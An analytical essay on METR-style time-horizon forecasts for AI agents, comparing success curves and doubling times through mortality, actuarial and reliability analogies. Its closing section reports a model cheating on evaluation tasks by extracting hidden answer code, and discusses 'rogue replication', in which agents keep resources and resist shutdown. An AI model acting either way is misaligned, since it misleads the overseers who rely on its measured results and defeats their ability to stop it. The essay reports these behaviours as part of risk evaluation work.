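Newman (2018), in *Errors as a primary cause of late-life mortality deceleration and plateaus*, argued that recording errors alone could flatten the mortality curve at late ages. Suppose that at age 50 one person in 1,000 has a wrong age on record, with overstated and understated ages equally common. People whose recorded age is ten years too high have the death rates of younger people, so they outlive the others in their recorded age group and make up over 13% of it by a recorded age of 100. People with understated ages die faster than the rest of their group and almost none are left by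 then, so the errors do not cancel out. In Newman's simulations, error rates below one in 10,000 could produce a plateau.

Newman (2018), in *Plane inclinations*, applied this to the Italian study. Error rates below one in 500 turned a steadily rising Gompertz curve into something close to the plateau Barbi and colleagues reported. Newman also refitted the mid-life curve to 861 age ranges, and the Italian study's range, 65 to 80, made the late-life plateau look largest. This second criticism affects the contrast with mid-life more than the plateau itself, because the test of the slope after 105 does not use the younger ages.

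Kenneth Wachter, who co-wrote the Italian study, replied in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus* (2018) by working out what Newman's error rates would imply. On the Gompertz curve that Newman used, only 64 in a million 100-year-olds live to 110. If even 250 in a million people had records that made them ten years too old, most recorded 110-year-olds would really be 100. But the researchers had copies of the birth registrations for every Italian over 110 in the study, and officials had entered those births in order, in a separate bound volume for each year, so a clerk could hardly have put a birth in the wrong decade.

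I find this reply convincing for people over 110, but most of the evidence for the plateau comes from people aged 105 to 108, whose birth registrations the researchers did not collect in the same way. Repeating Wachter's calculation at 105 gives a share of wrong ages between roughly 8% and 30%, depending on which of Newman's error rates we use, and that is much harder to dismiss as absurd. Several documents can also contain the same error. Carrie White held a record as one of the world's oldest people until 2012, when an old document showed that a clerk had recorded her age as 116 instead of 102, and every later document had repeated the mistake.

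Later studies with more data still disagree. Alvarez, Villavicencio and colleagues (2021), in *Regularities in human mortality after age 105*, analysed more than 13,000 validated records from eight populations without assuming a formula for the mortality curve, and concluded that the risk of death levels off. Dang, Camarda and colleagues, in *The question of the human mortality plateau*, followed 3,789 French people from age 105 until all had died and found that the risk kept rising.

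The two studies have similar estimates but different conclusions. Alvarez and colleagues estimated that the hazard for French women rose from 0.64 at age 105 to about 0.8 at 110, a Gompertz slope of about 0.045. Dang and colleagues found a slope of about 0.06. Both slopes are above zero but well below the mid-life slope, and the disagreement is partly over whether to call such a slow rise a plateau. Even a slow rise makes a large difference to extrapolation. Starting from a hazard of 0.645, about one 105-year-old in 630 would reach 115 if the hazard stayed constant, and about one in 6,900 if it rose with a slope of 0.06.

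In *The curse of the plateau* (2022), Carlo Giovanni Camarda, a co-author of both studies, tested whether data of this size could settle the question. He simulated deaths from known hazards and then tried to recover those hazards from the simulated data. Before age 110, only a Gompertz increase was detectable. After 110, the standard tests regularly selected a plateau, whatever the true hazard was. A plateau is the simplest model, and there are too few survivors at those ages to support a more complex one. Among French women, 8,990 reached 105 and only 18 reached 113.

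*Human mortality at extreme age* reports that a constant hazard after 108 fits the Italian, French and international records well, with a 49% chance of surviving each further year. Most recently, Patricio and Missov (2026, *Rescheduled, not redefined*) fitted the gamma-frailty curve above to twelve populations and found that the plateau began about a quarter of a year later with each successive birth year, passing 108 in the youngest generations. Dang and colleagues may therefore have studied ages too young to show it. This would explain much of the conflict, but the highest starting ages are projections beyond the data, and nobody has individually checked the recorded ages used to estimate them. Patricio and Missov say their results do not settle the argument over the Italian records.

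Mislabelled tasks can give a benchmark a false tail in the same way. Suppose the 4-hour agent from earlier sections follows the exponential curve, so it completes 0.1% of 40-hour tasks. Suppose also that 2% of the tasks labelled 40 hours really take a person only 4. The agent passes half of those, which raises its recorded success rate at 40 hours to 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. An analyst would take this for evidence of a long tail, although about nine in ten of the passes come from mislabelled tasks.

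Two per cent is realistic. If the errors in METR's expert time estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the spread given earlier (80% within a factor of four) implies that about one estimate in 60 is at least ten times too long. The long tasks that agents pass are most worth timing again, because the wrong labels are concentrated among them.

### Carrying a decay curve past the last observed year

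Insurers face the tail problem when claims take decades to settle. The Casualty Actuarial Society's teaching notes, *Estimating Tail Factors*, give the example of American workers' compensation, where payments can continue for 30 years or more but the standard regulatory data cover only ten. The insurer has to set aside money now for the later years.

Actuaries track how the total cost of claims from one year's accidents grows as the claims age. If the total rises from $10 million to $10.2 million in a year, the growth ratio is 1.02. The tail factor is the product of all the ratios after the last one observed, so a tail factor of 1.08 means the insurer expects the total to grow another 8%.

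One common method fits a decay curve to the observed growth and extends it beyond the data. For a total that grew by 2% in year 10, the table compares a curve on which growth shrinks by a fifth each year with one on which growth is inversely proportional to the square of the year number.

| Growth in the total | Year 7 | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Year 20 | All years after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
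| Exponential decay | 3.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 8% |
| Inverse-square decay | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 21% |

The curves are almost identical for the last four observed years, but on a $10 million total one implies a further $0.8 million and the other $2.1 million. If all payments are assumed to stop after year 30, the second figure falls to $1.3 million, so the choice of final year matters nearly as much as the choice of curve. The oldest shortcut, the Bondy method, repeats the last observed ratio as the tail factor. Here that gives 2%, the same as an exponential curve in which growth halves every year.

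Actuaries deal with the tail partly by calculating it in more than one way. In one filing, PCRB, the bureau that files workers' compensation rates in Pennsylvania, estimated the growth in losses after year 20 with both a linear decay and a Weibull curve. In another, it used a linear decay and an exponential one. Actuaries also test methods on old claims whose later history is known. *The Estimation of Loss Development Tail Factors* (2013), a survey by a working party of the Casualty Actuarial Society, compared several methods' predictions with what happened after year 10.

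Forecasters could also extend an agent's curve the way an actuary closes a life table, by holding the hazard constant beyond the last reliable data. If the 4-hour agent's hazard stays constant after 30 hours, its success rate on 160-hour tasks falls from 6% to 1.4% on the log-logistic curve and from 0.2% to 0.02% on the Weibull. This makes both forecasts more pessimistic but doesn't reconcile them, because the two curves already have different hazards at 30 hours.

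### What a record without failures can prove

Reliability engineers often have to judge a system that has never failed in testing. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

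For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With one failure in n trials, the upper limit is about 4.7/n, so the same claim would take about 470 trials.

Under the 3/n rule, tests become impractically long when failures have to be extremely rare. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule, a test would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years.

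Engineers had hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli replied that programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and that proving independence would take as much testing as proving the reliability itself.

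Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone with no prior opinion should expect from a system that has run for T hours without failing. If every constant failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

T/(T + t).

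This is the log-logistic curve with β = 1. It comes from the same integral as the mixture of constant hazards described earlier, but here the spread of hazards represents ignorance about one system. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has only a one-half chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and a 99% chance of running just ten more. Claiming much higher reliability requires good reasons for confidence from before the test began.

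Littlewood and John Rushby's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012) pairs a complex system with a backup simple enough that it might have no faults. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any fault, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid here because a perfect backup works however hard the input is. A simple checker that blocks bad output could make an AI agent more reliable in the same way, but only on work where a simple program can recognise a bad result.

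### How many tasks a 99% horizon needs

An agent's reliability on short tasks matters because, as METR notes, some critical work that is hard to check is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon takes about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, which agrees with the 3/n rule, since 3/300 is 1%.

Three hundred tasks is a minimum. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has only a 5% chance of passing all of them. It will fail three on average, while an agent at 98% will fail six, and chance can easily hide that difference. Telling the two apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 1,550 tasks.

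The evaluator also has to know which task lengths to test. For the 4-hour agent, the 99% horizon ranges from 12 seconds to three and a half minutes across the exponential, Weibull, log-logistic and log-normal curves. This range covers about four doublings of task length, so testing 300 tasks per doubling would require about 1,200 tasks, whereas METR's whole 1.1 suite has 228. METR adds that very short tasks are harder to design and that the time people take on them is harder to measure reliably.

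Broken tasks set a stricter limit. If a share e of tasks is impossible to pass and the agent succeeds on a share s of the sound ones, its measured success rate is s(1 − e). With one broken task in 300, the agent must pass 99.33% of the sound tasks to reach a measured 99%. On the 4-hour agent's log-logistic curve, that shortens the estimated 99% horizon by about 40%. Even if only 0.1% of tasks were broken, the estimate would shorten by about 13%, which is why METR asks for label errors far below 1%.

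Inspecting every failure helps to find such tasks, but a faulty scorer can also pass bad work. Reviewers who look only at failures will miss those cases, and their corrections would make the agent look more reliable than it is.

Distinguishing the Weibull from the log-logistic by their short-task tails takes still more tasks. On tasks of about 1.2 seconds, the 4-hour agent fails 0.1% of the time under the log-logistic and 0.24% under the Weibull. Separating those rates, again with a 5% risk of error each way, takes about 8,500 tasks. Hamilton estimated that more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks would be necessary at failure rates around 0.01%. His example gives both curves the same rate, which must be a slip, but the estimate is reasonable because 20,000 tasks would produce about two failures at a rate of 0.01% and about ten at 0.05%. Hamilton also warned that very short tasks differ in kind from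 long ones, so even a clear result might not show which curve is right for month-long work.

Running the same tasks more often is much cheaper than writing thousands of new ones, but it adds little, because an agent tends to get the same result each time. If ρ is the correlation between two runs of one task, r runs are worth

r/(1 + (r − 1)ρ)

runs on separate tasks. For GPT-5 near its 50% horizon, ρ is about two thirds, assuming that it passes half the time on the tasks where its results are mixed. METR's six runs per task are then worth about 1.4 separate tasks, and even a million runs would be worth no more than 1.5.

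The problem can be worse at 99%. Suppose an agent always fails one kind of task, which makes up 1% of the total, and never fails any other. An evaluator who picks one task at random and runs it 300 times has a 99% chance of seeing 300 passes. Applying the 3/n rule to those runs would seem to show a failure rate below 1%, but they amount to a single trial because they all use the same task drawn from the population. Repeated runs are the right evidence for a company that wants an agent to do one fixed job every night, provided the inputs also stay the same.

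## How the choice of curve moves forecast dates

Nobody can yet measure a 99% horizon, so forecasters who need one have to calculate it from the 50% horizon and an assumed curve. The curves fitted to the 4-hour agent give 99% horizons from 12 seconds to three and a half minutes, a 17-fold range. When horizons grow exponentially, even a 17-fold difference delays the forecast date by months rather than decades.

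### From a ratio to a number of months

Suppose that h doubles every D months and that the success curve keeps its shape. The horizon at success rate p, written T_p, is then always the same fraction of h. The 50% horizon reaches a given length L when h = L. The p-horizon reaches L only when h has grown to L × (h/T_p). That growth takes log₂(h/T_p) doublings of D months each, so

lag = D × log₂(h/T_p).

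If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, for example, it lags by log₂5, or about 2.3, doublings. With a doubling time of four months, agents reach any given task length at 80% success about nine months after they reach it at 50%.

The formula does not include L, so the wait is the same for one-minute and one-day tasks. T_p is a fixed fraction of h, so it also doubles every D months. The choice of curve therefore changes the forecast date but not the growth rate.

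The table shows the formula's results for the four curves from the worked example. All but the exponential have the same 80% horizon. The last two columns start from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in December 2026, which is roughly the horizon of the newest models.

| Curve | h/T₉₉ | Lag from 50% to 99%, D = 4 | Lag from 50% to 99%, D = 7 | Wait for a one-hour 99% horizon, D = 4 | Wait for a one-hour 99% horizon, D = 7 |
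|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 69 | 24 months | 43 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Log-normal | 185 | 30 months | 53 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| Log-logistic | 520 | 36 months | 63 months | 15 months | 26 months |
| Weibull | 1,160 | 41 months | 71 months | 19 months | 34 months |

If time horizons double every four months, agents would complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time by March 2027 under the exponential curve and by July 2028 under the Weibull. The refits give good reason to reject the exponential curve, and with it the earliest date. METR's results cannot distinguish between the Weibull and the log-logistic, but the dates from those two curves are less than five months apart.

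If two estimates of a horizon differ by a factor of F, their forecast dates differ by D × log₂F months, where D is the doubling time in months. A factor of two therefore shifts the date by one doubling time, and a factor of ten shifts it by about 3.3 doubling times. Ord's 20-fold gap between the Weibull and log-logistic 99% horizons becomes 17 months at D = 4 and 30 months at D = 7. Most of that gap came from fitting the slopes of the two curves separately. When the curves agree at 80%, the gap is 2.2-fold, which shifts the date by 5 to 8 months.

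The choice of curve changes the lag more at higher success rates. At 99.9% and D = 4, the lag is 38 months with the exponential, 54 with the log-logistic and 63 with the Weibull.

### How fast horizons are doubling

Every lag is proportional to the doubling time, so an error in the doubling time matters more for longer-range forecasts. On the 1.1 suite, METR estimates a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019 and 130.8 days since 2023. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had already reported a shortening, from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025.

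*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the 1.1 results, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. The slowdown has not come yet. Faisal reports the same doubling time from METR's November 2026 results, so the four-month columns in the table are much closer to the current pace than the seven-month ones.

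The measured speed of progress depends partly on the tasks. For models since 2023, the old suite gave a doubling time of 165.3 days and the new one 130.8. That difference alone changes the Weibull's lag to 99% by more than 11 months, over twice the gap between the Weibull and the log-logistic. In the January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa relays a related concern from METR's Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if the estimated human times for the longest tasks are systematically too high or too low.

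Forecasts made early in 2026 show that an error in the doubling time D can quickly move dates more than an error in the curve. A February forecast of the economics of autonomous agents, which used a Weibull curve with k = 0.7 and a seven-month doubling time, had the 50% horizon reaching 40 hours in November 2027. Models reached about that horizon on METR's new suite a year earlier. In the same forecast, lowering k from 0.7 to 0.5 moved the dates for occasional success at month-long work by only four to seven months. Cotra's January forecast did better because it allowed for a faster trend. The long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, while Cotra's median was 24 hours and the 80th percentile was 40.

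Progress may be speeding up again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate is also for general capability, not time horizons. If horizons sped up in proportion, D would halve, and so would every lag in the table and every gap between curves.

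### Whether the curve keeps its shape

All of this assumes a fixed shape, and small changes in shape have large effects at 99%. On a Weibull curve with shape parameter k, the 50% and 99% horizons are 6.1/k doublings apart. That is 12.2 doublings when k is 0.5, 10.2 when it is 0.6 and 8.7 when it is 0.7.

Suppose h doubles three times in a year, an eightfold rise. If k stays at 0.6, the 99% horizon also rises eightfold. If k increases to 0.7, the 99% horizon rises about 22-fold, and if k decreases to 0.5, it less than doubles. Hamilton's fitted values of k for leading models range from 0.6 to 0.9, so a drift of 0.1 would be hard to notice.

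The main argument for a fixed shape is that METR's 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, which leads METR to expect a similar trend at higher reliability. But METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so the similarity between the trends mostly means that the slope β has not changed much. It cannot reveal a change confined to the short-task tail.

Barry found that one shared slope predicts held-out tasks better than separate slopes, and Nguyen and Fithian replicated this. The result also favours a fixed shape, but the separate slopes are noisy enough to hide a slow drift. Neither analysis included the more useful comparison, a shared slope that changes steadily with release date, which takes only one more parameter.

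*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the main case for drift. It regressed METR's fitted slopes on release date and found that success curves had been getting flatter. The trend was noisy, with an R² of about 0.3 even among OpenAI's models alone. It was statistically significant for OpenAI's models, but became significant for all companies together only with the addition of Claude Opus 4.5.

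Opus 4.5 had an unusually flat curve. Converting METR's slopes to the β used here gives Opus 4.5 a value of 0.58, compared with 0.84 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.55 for people. A commenter on the post doubted that there was any trend before Opus 4.5, and listed the ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon for successive OpenAI models. It was 5.5 for GPT-4, 4.4 for o3, 5.2 for GPT-5 and 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which looks like scatter.

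The commenter's view seems better supported. The regression uses slopes estimated before METR removed the penalty that had flattened every curve, so someone would have to redo the analysis before it could provide much evidence. Slopes also depend heavily on the tasks. Zhao found β above 1 for nearly half the models on METR's first suite but for almost none on the current one, so changing the suite may have altered the slopes more than years of progress did.

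If curves were flattening, forecasts of near-certain success at short tasks would move later, and forecasts of rare success at long tasks would move earlier. On a log-logistic curve at D = 4, a fall in β from 0.84 to 0.58 lengthens the lag to 99% from 32 months to 46. It also raises the success rate on tasks much longer than h.

### Growth measured against human reliability

The same post uses the slopes to argue that horizons are growing much faster than METR's chart suggests. Its author objects to a fixed 50% standard because people do not meet it on long tasks either. In METR's log-logistic fit, people succeed on about 3% of month-long tasks. The author instead defines the horizon as the task length at which the agent's curve crosses the human one. By that measure, GPT-5's horizon was about four and a half hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

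Measured this way, horizons doubled every 1.9 months instead of every 6.8. If this exponential trend continued, they would reach one month in December 2026, compared with November 2030 for the 50% horizon.

Much of the extra speed can come from changes in slope. Rearranging the earlier formula for the crossing point t gives

log(t/h₁) = β₂ log(h₁/h₂)/(β₁ − β₂),

where 1 stands for the agent and 2 for people. If GPT-5's 50% horizon had stayed the same while the gap between its slope and the human slope halved, the right-hand side would have doubled, and the crossing would have moved from four and a half hours to more than eight. As the gap closes, the crossing goes to infinity. The author therefore preferred a hyperbolic trend, which reaches infinity on a definite date. That trend had 99% of the statistical weight in a comparison with an exponential, though the author warned that the result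 was sensitive to which models were included.

The hyperbolic trend predicted that models would exceed METR's human success rates at every task length by 2 September 2026. If people could complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% on METR's fitted curve, the date moved to late December 2026, and if they could complete 80%, it moved to April 2027. These dates are close together, but the measurements behind them are unstable. Opus 4.5 crossed METR's human curve at 840,000 years, as mentioned earlier, but crossed the 50% version at 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

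The objection to treating 50% as "human level" is fair, but it doesn't justify shortening the doubling time in the lag formula. A crossing point can increase faster than before even while the agent's own 50%, 80% and 99% horizons all grow at the old rate.

### Four growth paths through the same data

Forecasts also depend on whether horizons keep growing exponentially. Jonas Moss tested this in February 2026 by fitting METR's task results and the trend over time together in one Bayesian model. METR fits them one after the other.

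Moss's model, like Nguyen and Fithian's second model, lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, and a task two standard deviations harder is as hard as an average task about 22 times as long.

The ability of AI models then follows one of four paths over calendar time. A straight line gives exponential growth in horizons, a quadratic and a power law both allow growth to speed up, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted the 1.1 results about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about six points, and the average squared error of their predicted probabilities was 0.067 for each. Their forecasts still differed strongly, and on the saturating path agents almost never reached a one-month horizon.

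Kwa replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the paths would probably fit those years badly. He guessed that the best fit would be the straight line or a slightly steeper power law. Moss then refitted the model to both suites combined, and the four scores were even closer, within about three points. All four paths poorly fit a visible bend in the trend before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their similar scores do not mean that any of them describes the whole period well.

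Moss also calculated both of the 80% horizons described earlier, the "typical" one for tasks of average difficulty and the "marginal" one for randomly chosen tasks. They differ about tenfold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the straight-line path, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's own figure of 15 minutes.

Moss then estimated when the 80% horizon would reach 125 years of human work. With equal weight on the quadratic and the power law, the average date was June 2030 for the typical horizon and April 2031 for the marginal one, a difference of 0.9 years. On the straight-line path the difference was about 1.7 years. The lag formula gives the same answer, because the ratio of 21.1 to 0.8 is 26, or 4.7 doublings, which take 20 months at 4.3 months each. The difference is smaller on the quadratic and power-law paths because horizons are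 doubling faster by the time they get that long.

Kwa and Barry disputed the size of the gap. Moss had described METR's 80% horizon as roughly the typical horizon. Kwa pointed out that METR's fit uses every run on every task of a given length, including the unusually hard ones, which makes it closer to the marginal horizon. Moss accepted that METR's figure was not the typical horizon but doubted that it was the marginal one. For Opus 4.5, Moss's marginal horizon was about 5 minutes and METR's figure was 42 minutes.

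Barry had built a similar Bayesian model, also to estimate the marginal horizon, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the strongest models. Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured. Moss treated those estimates as exact, so a task with a bad estimate looked unusually hard or easy, which widened the spread of difficulty. Barry estimated that spread only from tasks with measured times. Moss agreed that this would explain the shorter marginal horizons, and thought that estimates of the 80% horizon would depend mostly on prior assumptions until someone modelled the human times properly.

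Twice METR's 42 minutes is about 17 times Moss's 5 minutes, which moves a forecast date by 16 months if the time horizon doubles every 4 months (D = 4). Analysts who use the same data and success level and all fit a logistic curve can therefore disagree by as much as the exponential and Weibull forecasts differ at 99%.

### A plateau that has not appeared

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth might already be slowing. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, to the horizons of 15 leading models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fitted curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

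That comparison favours the sigmoid, because the sigmoid has an extra parameter and Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising this same error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. When the error is measured in minutes, the few most recent models dominate the total. METR also advises caution about sigmoid fits because the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different plateaus.

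A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point. The best models released around the fitted curve's inflection point, June 2025, had horizons of about two hours, so the curve should level off at roughly four hours. METR later added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. After the March correction to METR's code, the model's estimated horizon was 12 hours, and even the lower end of the interval was 5.3 hours. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, written while 12 hours was the record, notes that this one noisy point seemed to invalidate a recent argument against exponential growth. Horizons have since reached about a working week.

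Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful version, in which a model's horizon is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning skill, each following its own sigmoid. Their fit put the first inflection in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The fitted curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then falls below it unless there is a new breakthrough. Exponential growth continues in the November results of Kinniment and colleagues, but a new breakthrough could explain that, so this version is hard to refute.

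Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. The data available then supported their concern, since Moss's saturating path fitted just as well as an exponential. But the specific claim that growth had passed its peak by mid-2025 has proved wrong.

A real plateau in horizons would affect the forecast date of a 99% horizon far more than the choice of curve would. To complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time, an agent needs a 50% horizon of 69 hours on the exponential curve and 1,160 hours on the Weibull curve. If 50% horizons levelled off at 500 hours, agents would reach the 69-hour threshold within months but never reach the 1,160-hour threshold.

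### When each doubling takes less time than the last

The opposite possibility is that growth keeps speeding up. METR's January note acknowledges a good argument for this. An artificial general intelligence could presumably do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which an exponential trend never reaches.

The AI Futures Model, from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, includes this possibility in its forecast of the first Automated Coder, an AI that could take over all of an AI company's programming. Its "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" parameter sets how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Kwa noted in January that there is little data on this parameter, and that changing it can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

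A simplified calculation shows why one number has so much power. Suppose each doubling takes r times as long as the previous one. Then n doublings take

D × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) = D × (1 − r^n)/(1 − r).

Moss uses 125 years of work as the horizon an Automated Coder needs. That is about 250,000 hours, or 12.6 doublings from 40 hours. Starting from a doubling time of four months:

| Each doubling takes | Months to a 125-year horizon | Date |
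|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 29 | Spring 2029 |
| The same time | 50 | Early 2031 |
| 10% more time than the last | 93 | Autumn 2034 |

The first and last dates are more than five years apart. In the first row, all the remaining doublings take only D/(1 − r), or 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in the spring of 2030. The AI Futures Model is more elaborate, but its forecast is also sensitive because a small change in r compounds over a dozen doublings.

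The choice of success curve matters less if growth speeds up. With r at 0.9, the lag to 99% falls from 36 months to 25 on the log-logistic and from 41 to 26 on the Weibull, so the two lags differ by less than two months.

Doubling times fell from 185 days in 2024 to around 110 in 2026, over roughly five doublings, which would fit an r of about 0.9. But those figures come from different suites, and Barry's correction for noisy task lengths would lower the most recent horizons more than the older ones. A single jump in speed, such as the one that came with reasoning models, would also produce this pattern without implying further acceleration.

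Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers what would happen if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic led to further acceleration. A naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. On that path, the lag between 50% and 99% success would shrink to a few months regardless of which curve is used. Forecasters can also avoid the growth factor by modelling research automation more directly. According to METR's February progress report, one of its researchers has published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model that estimates when AI will do nearly all AI research and development.

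### Other errors converted into months

Several other uncertainties also shift every horizon by some factor F. Each moves forecast dates by D × log₂F months, so its effect can be compared with that of the choice of curve. ErnestScribbler estimates that if METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. Accounting only for random uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%.

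The type of work matters much more than the choice of curve. According to METR's January note, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an agent must use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because agents perceive images poorly. Horizons are also far shorter for physical work than for software. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart using a broader capability index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons from the original AI 2027 scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

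| Source of the difference | Factor | Months at D = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting failed human attempts | 1.3 to 1.5 | 1 to 2 |
| Weibull or log-logistic, at 99% | 2.2 | 5 |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 | 5 |
| People who know the project or newcomers | 5 to 18 | 9 to 17 |
| Typical or marginal 80% horizon | about 10 | 13 |
| Weibull or exponential, at 99% | 17 | 16 |
| Extrapolated benchmark or company use, at 80% | 33 to 41 | 20 to 21 |
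| Software or visual computer use | 40 to 100 | 21 to 27 |

Several of these rows overlap, so adding them would count some effects twice. Part of Naam's gap, for instance, probably exists because company staff know their projects well and finish a given piece of work in fewer hours than METR's contractors would. Staff also hand agents messier work than a benchmark contains.

Converting Naam's gap into a fixed number of months also assumes that both horizons double at the same rate. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short time, but if the difference persists, D is longer for real work than for benchmarks, which lengthens every delay in the table.

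## What this means for forecasts of dangerous autonomy

METR has used time horizons to judge whether AI agents could soon cause a catastrophe on their own. Those judgements start from the 50% horizon, which depends little on the choice of curve. The choice matters more when inferring danger from that horizon, because a dangerous project may take much longer than the horizon or require reliability far above 50%.

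### How time horizons enter risk judgements

In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 and its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered two developments that could lead to an AI takeover. One is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other is "rogue replication", in which agents acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people, despite attempts to shut them down. METR found that incremental development beyond GPT-5, defined as a gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, was unlikely to produce either. That definition sets a limit on the gain instead of predicting it, so for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR asked what another six months of development might bring.

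METR estimated an upper bound by resampling its data many times. Each resample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR had measured at 2 hours 42 minutes. METR projected each trend forward from 60 days before the model's release, in case OpenAI was using similar models internally by then. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most ways of doing this calculation would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either threat.

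METR did not say what horizon would be high enough. It argued that agents with a horizon below 20 hours would still fail more than half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a Flash game from playing it, and that their 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long. A tenfold speed-up would need almost complete automation, because reviewing an AI's code in detail can take more than a tenth as long as writing it. METR also expected agents to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Earlier agents had solved hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

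Twenty hours is only 0.6 doublings above 13 hours 25 minutes, a margin of about two months if horizons double every four months. Most of METR's safety margin therefore came from the gap between benchmarks and real work, which METR did not quantify. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, close to the bound for April, though the bound covered only OpenAI's models. The newest models have horizons of about 40 hours, one doubling above 20.

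The choice of curve also affects what a 20-hour horizon implies about longer tasks. With the shapes fitted to the 4-hour agent in earlier sections, an agent with a 20-hour horizon would complete a task that takes a working month (167 hours) 0.3% of the time on the exponential curve, 8% on the Weibull and 17% on the log-logistic. METR's argument that such an agent is too unreliable holds on all three curves, but success on month-long projects is negligible only on the exponential.

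By June 2026 even the 50% horizon had become hard to measure. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At a four-month doubling time, growth by a factor of 24 takes 18 months, which is longer than the gap between the exponential and the Weibull at 99% success.

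METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

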